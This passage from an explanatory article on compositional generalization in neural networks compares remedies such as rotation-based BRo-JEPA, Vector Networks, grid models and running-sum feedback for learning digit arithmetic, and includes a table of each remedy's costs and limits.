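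This is only indirect evidence about digit rules, because the task doesn't require computing an answer from the digits. According to the paper's discussion of a similar test with curves, a network can reconstruct an input well by copying it. On those curves, two standard designs had lower errors than Vector Networks on the hardest combinations until the researchers hid part of the input. Vector Networks are also much slower to run, because they must search for suitable components for each image.

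### Whether the network learned the rule or received it

BRo-JEPA can apply +7 after training on +1, but its designers had already defined +7 as seven equal steps. A critic could therefore say that people supplied the arithmetic and the network learned only to recognise digits and place them on a circle. The same criticism applies to Wei's grid, and it resembles the earlier criticism of a network that could move only whole rows and columns.

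A common argument is that every learner needs some bias. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, this bias can come from the network's design, extra data, a penalty or earlier training. The paper also argues that the chance of finding a compositional solution drops sharply as the number of unseen combinations grows.

The reply is correct, but biases still differ, and one way to compare them is to ask which rules each design could never learn. Rotation can always be undone, so it can't represent an operation that turns two different digits into the same one, such as doubling a digit and keeping the last digit of the result, which turns both 3 and 8 into 6. BRo-JEPA would fail on that operation however much data it had, whereas a standard network could at least fit it. Its 99.44% is therefore evidence about learning cyclic operations.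 Jha and colleagues limit their claim to tasks where the designer knows the structure.

On the other hand, the critic overstates how much the structure provides. Classifiers with the same rotation reached only 54.5%, transformers failed on Wei's grid, and DeepProbLog, which had addition built in, misread nearly every digit in MNIST-Half. In each case, the model still had to learn something that the structure did not provide.

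This objection applies less to feedback on running sums, which requires just as much knowledge from the designer, but only during training. The finished network is an ordinary transformer that multiplies without the readouts, so its success shows that a standard network can represent the rule, which BRo-JEPA's success can't show.

### Costs and unseen orderings

| Remedy | What the designer has to provide | Main cost or limit | What was new in the test |
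|---|---|---|---|
| Added sums (Takemura and Inoue) | The addition rule and informative pairs | Some systems fail even when the digits are settled | Images of familiar digits |
| Prototypes (Andolfi and Giunchiglia) | The addition rule and one labelled image per digit | Images of the same digit must be similar | Images of familiar digits |
| Running sums (Bai and colleagues) | Every intermediate sum | Works for one task | Random problems of the same length |
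| Grid with local steps (Wei) | The digit products, the layout and each correct step | About one step per bit | Longer numbers |
| Rotation (Jha and colleagues) | The cyclic structure | Suits only cyclic operations | Operations |
| Vector Networks | No rule | Slow to run | Blends of familiar digits |

None of these experiments withheld one ordering of familiar digits from training and then tested the network on it. That test would be uninformative for the addition systems that read each image separately, because they give 3 then 2 the same sum as 2 then 3 whether or not they identify the digits correctly.

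The larger-digit task shows why these remedies may not work on other tasks. A network trained only on ascending pairs can simply output the right-hand digit even if it recognizes both digits perfectly, so labelling the digits would not correct it. Feedback on the intermediate question "which side is larger?" would not help either, because the answer is "right" in all 45 training pairs. The remaining options, both from earlier sections, are to add reversed pairs to the training data or use a design that ignores order.
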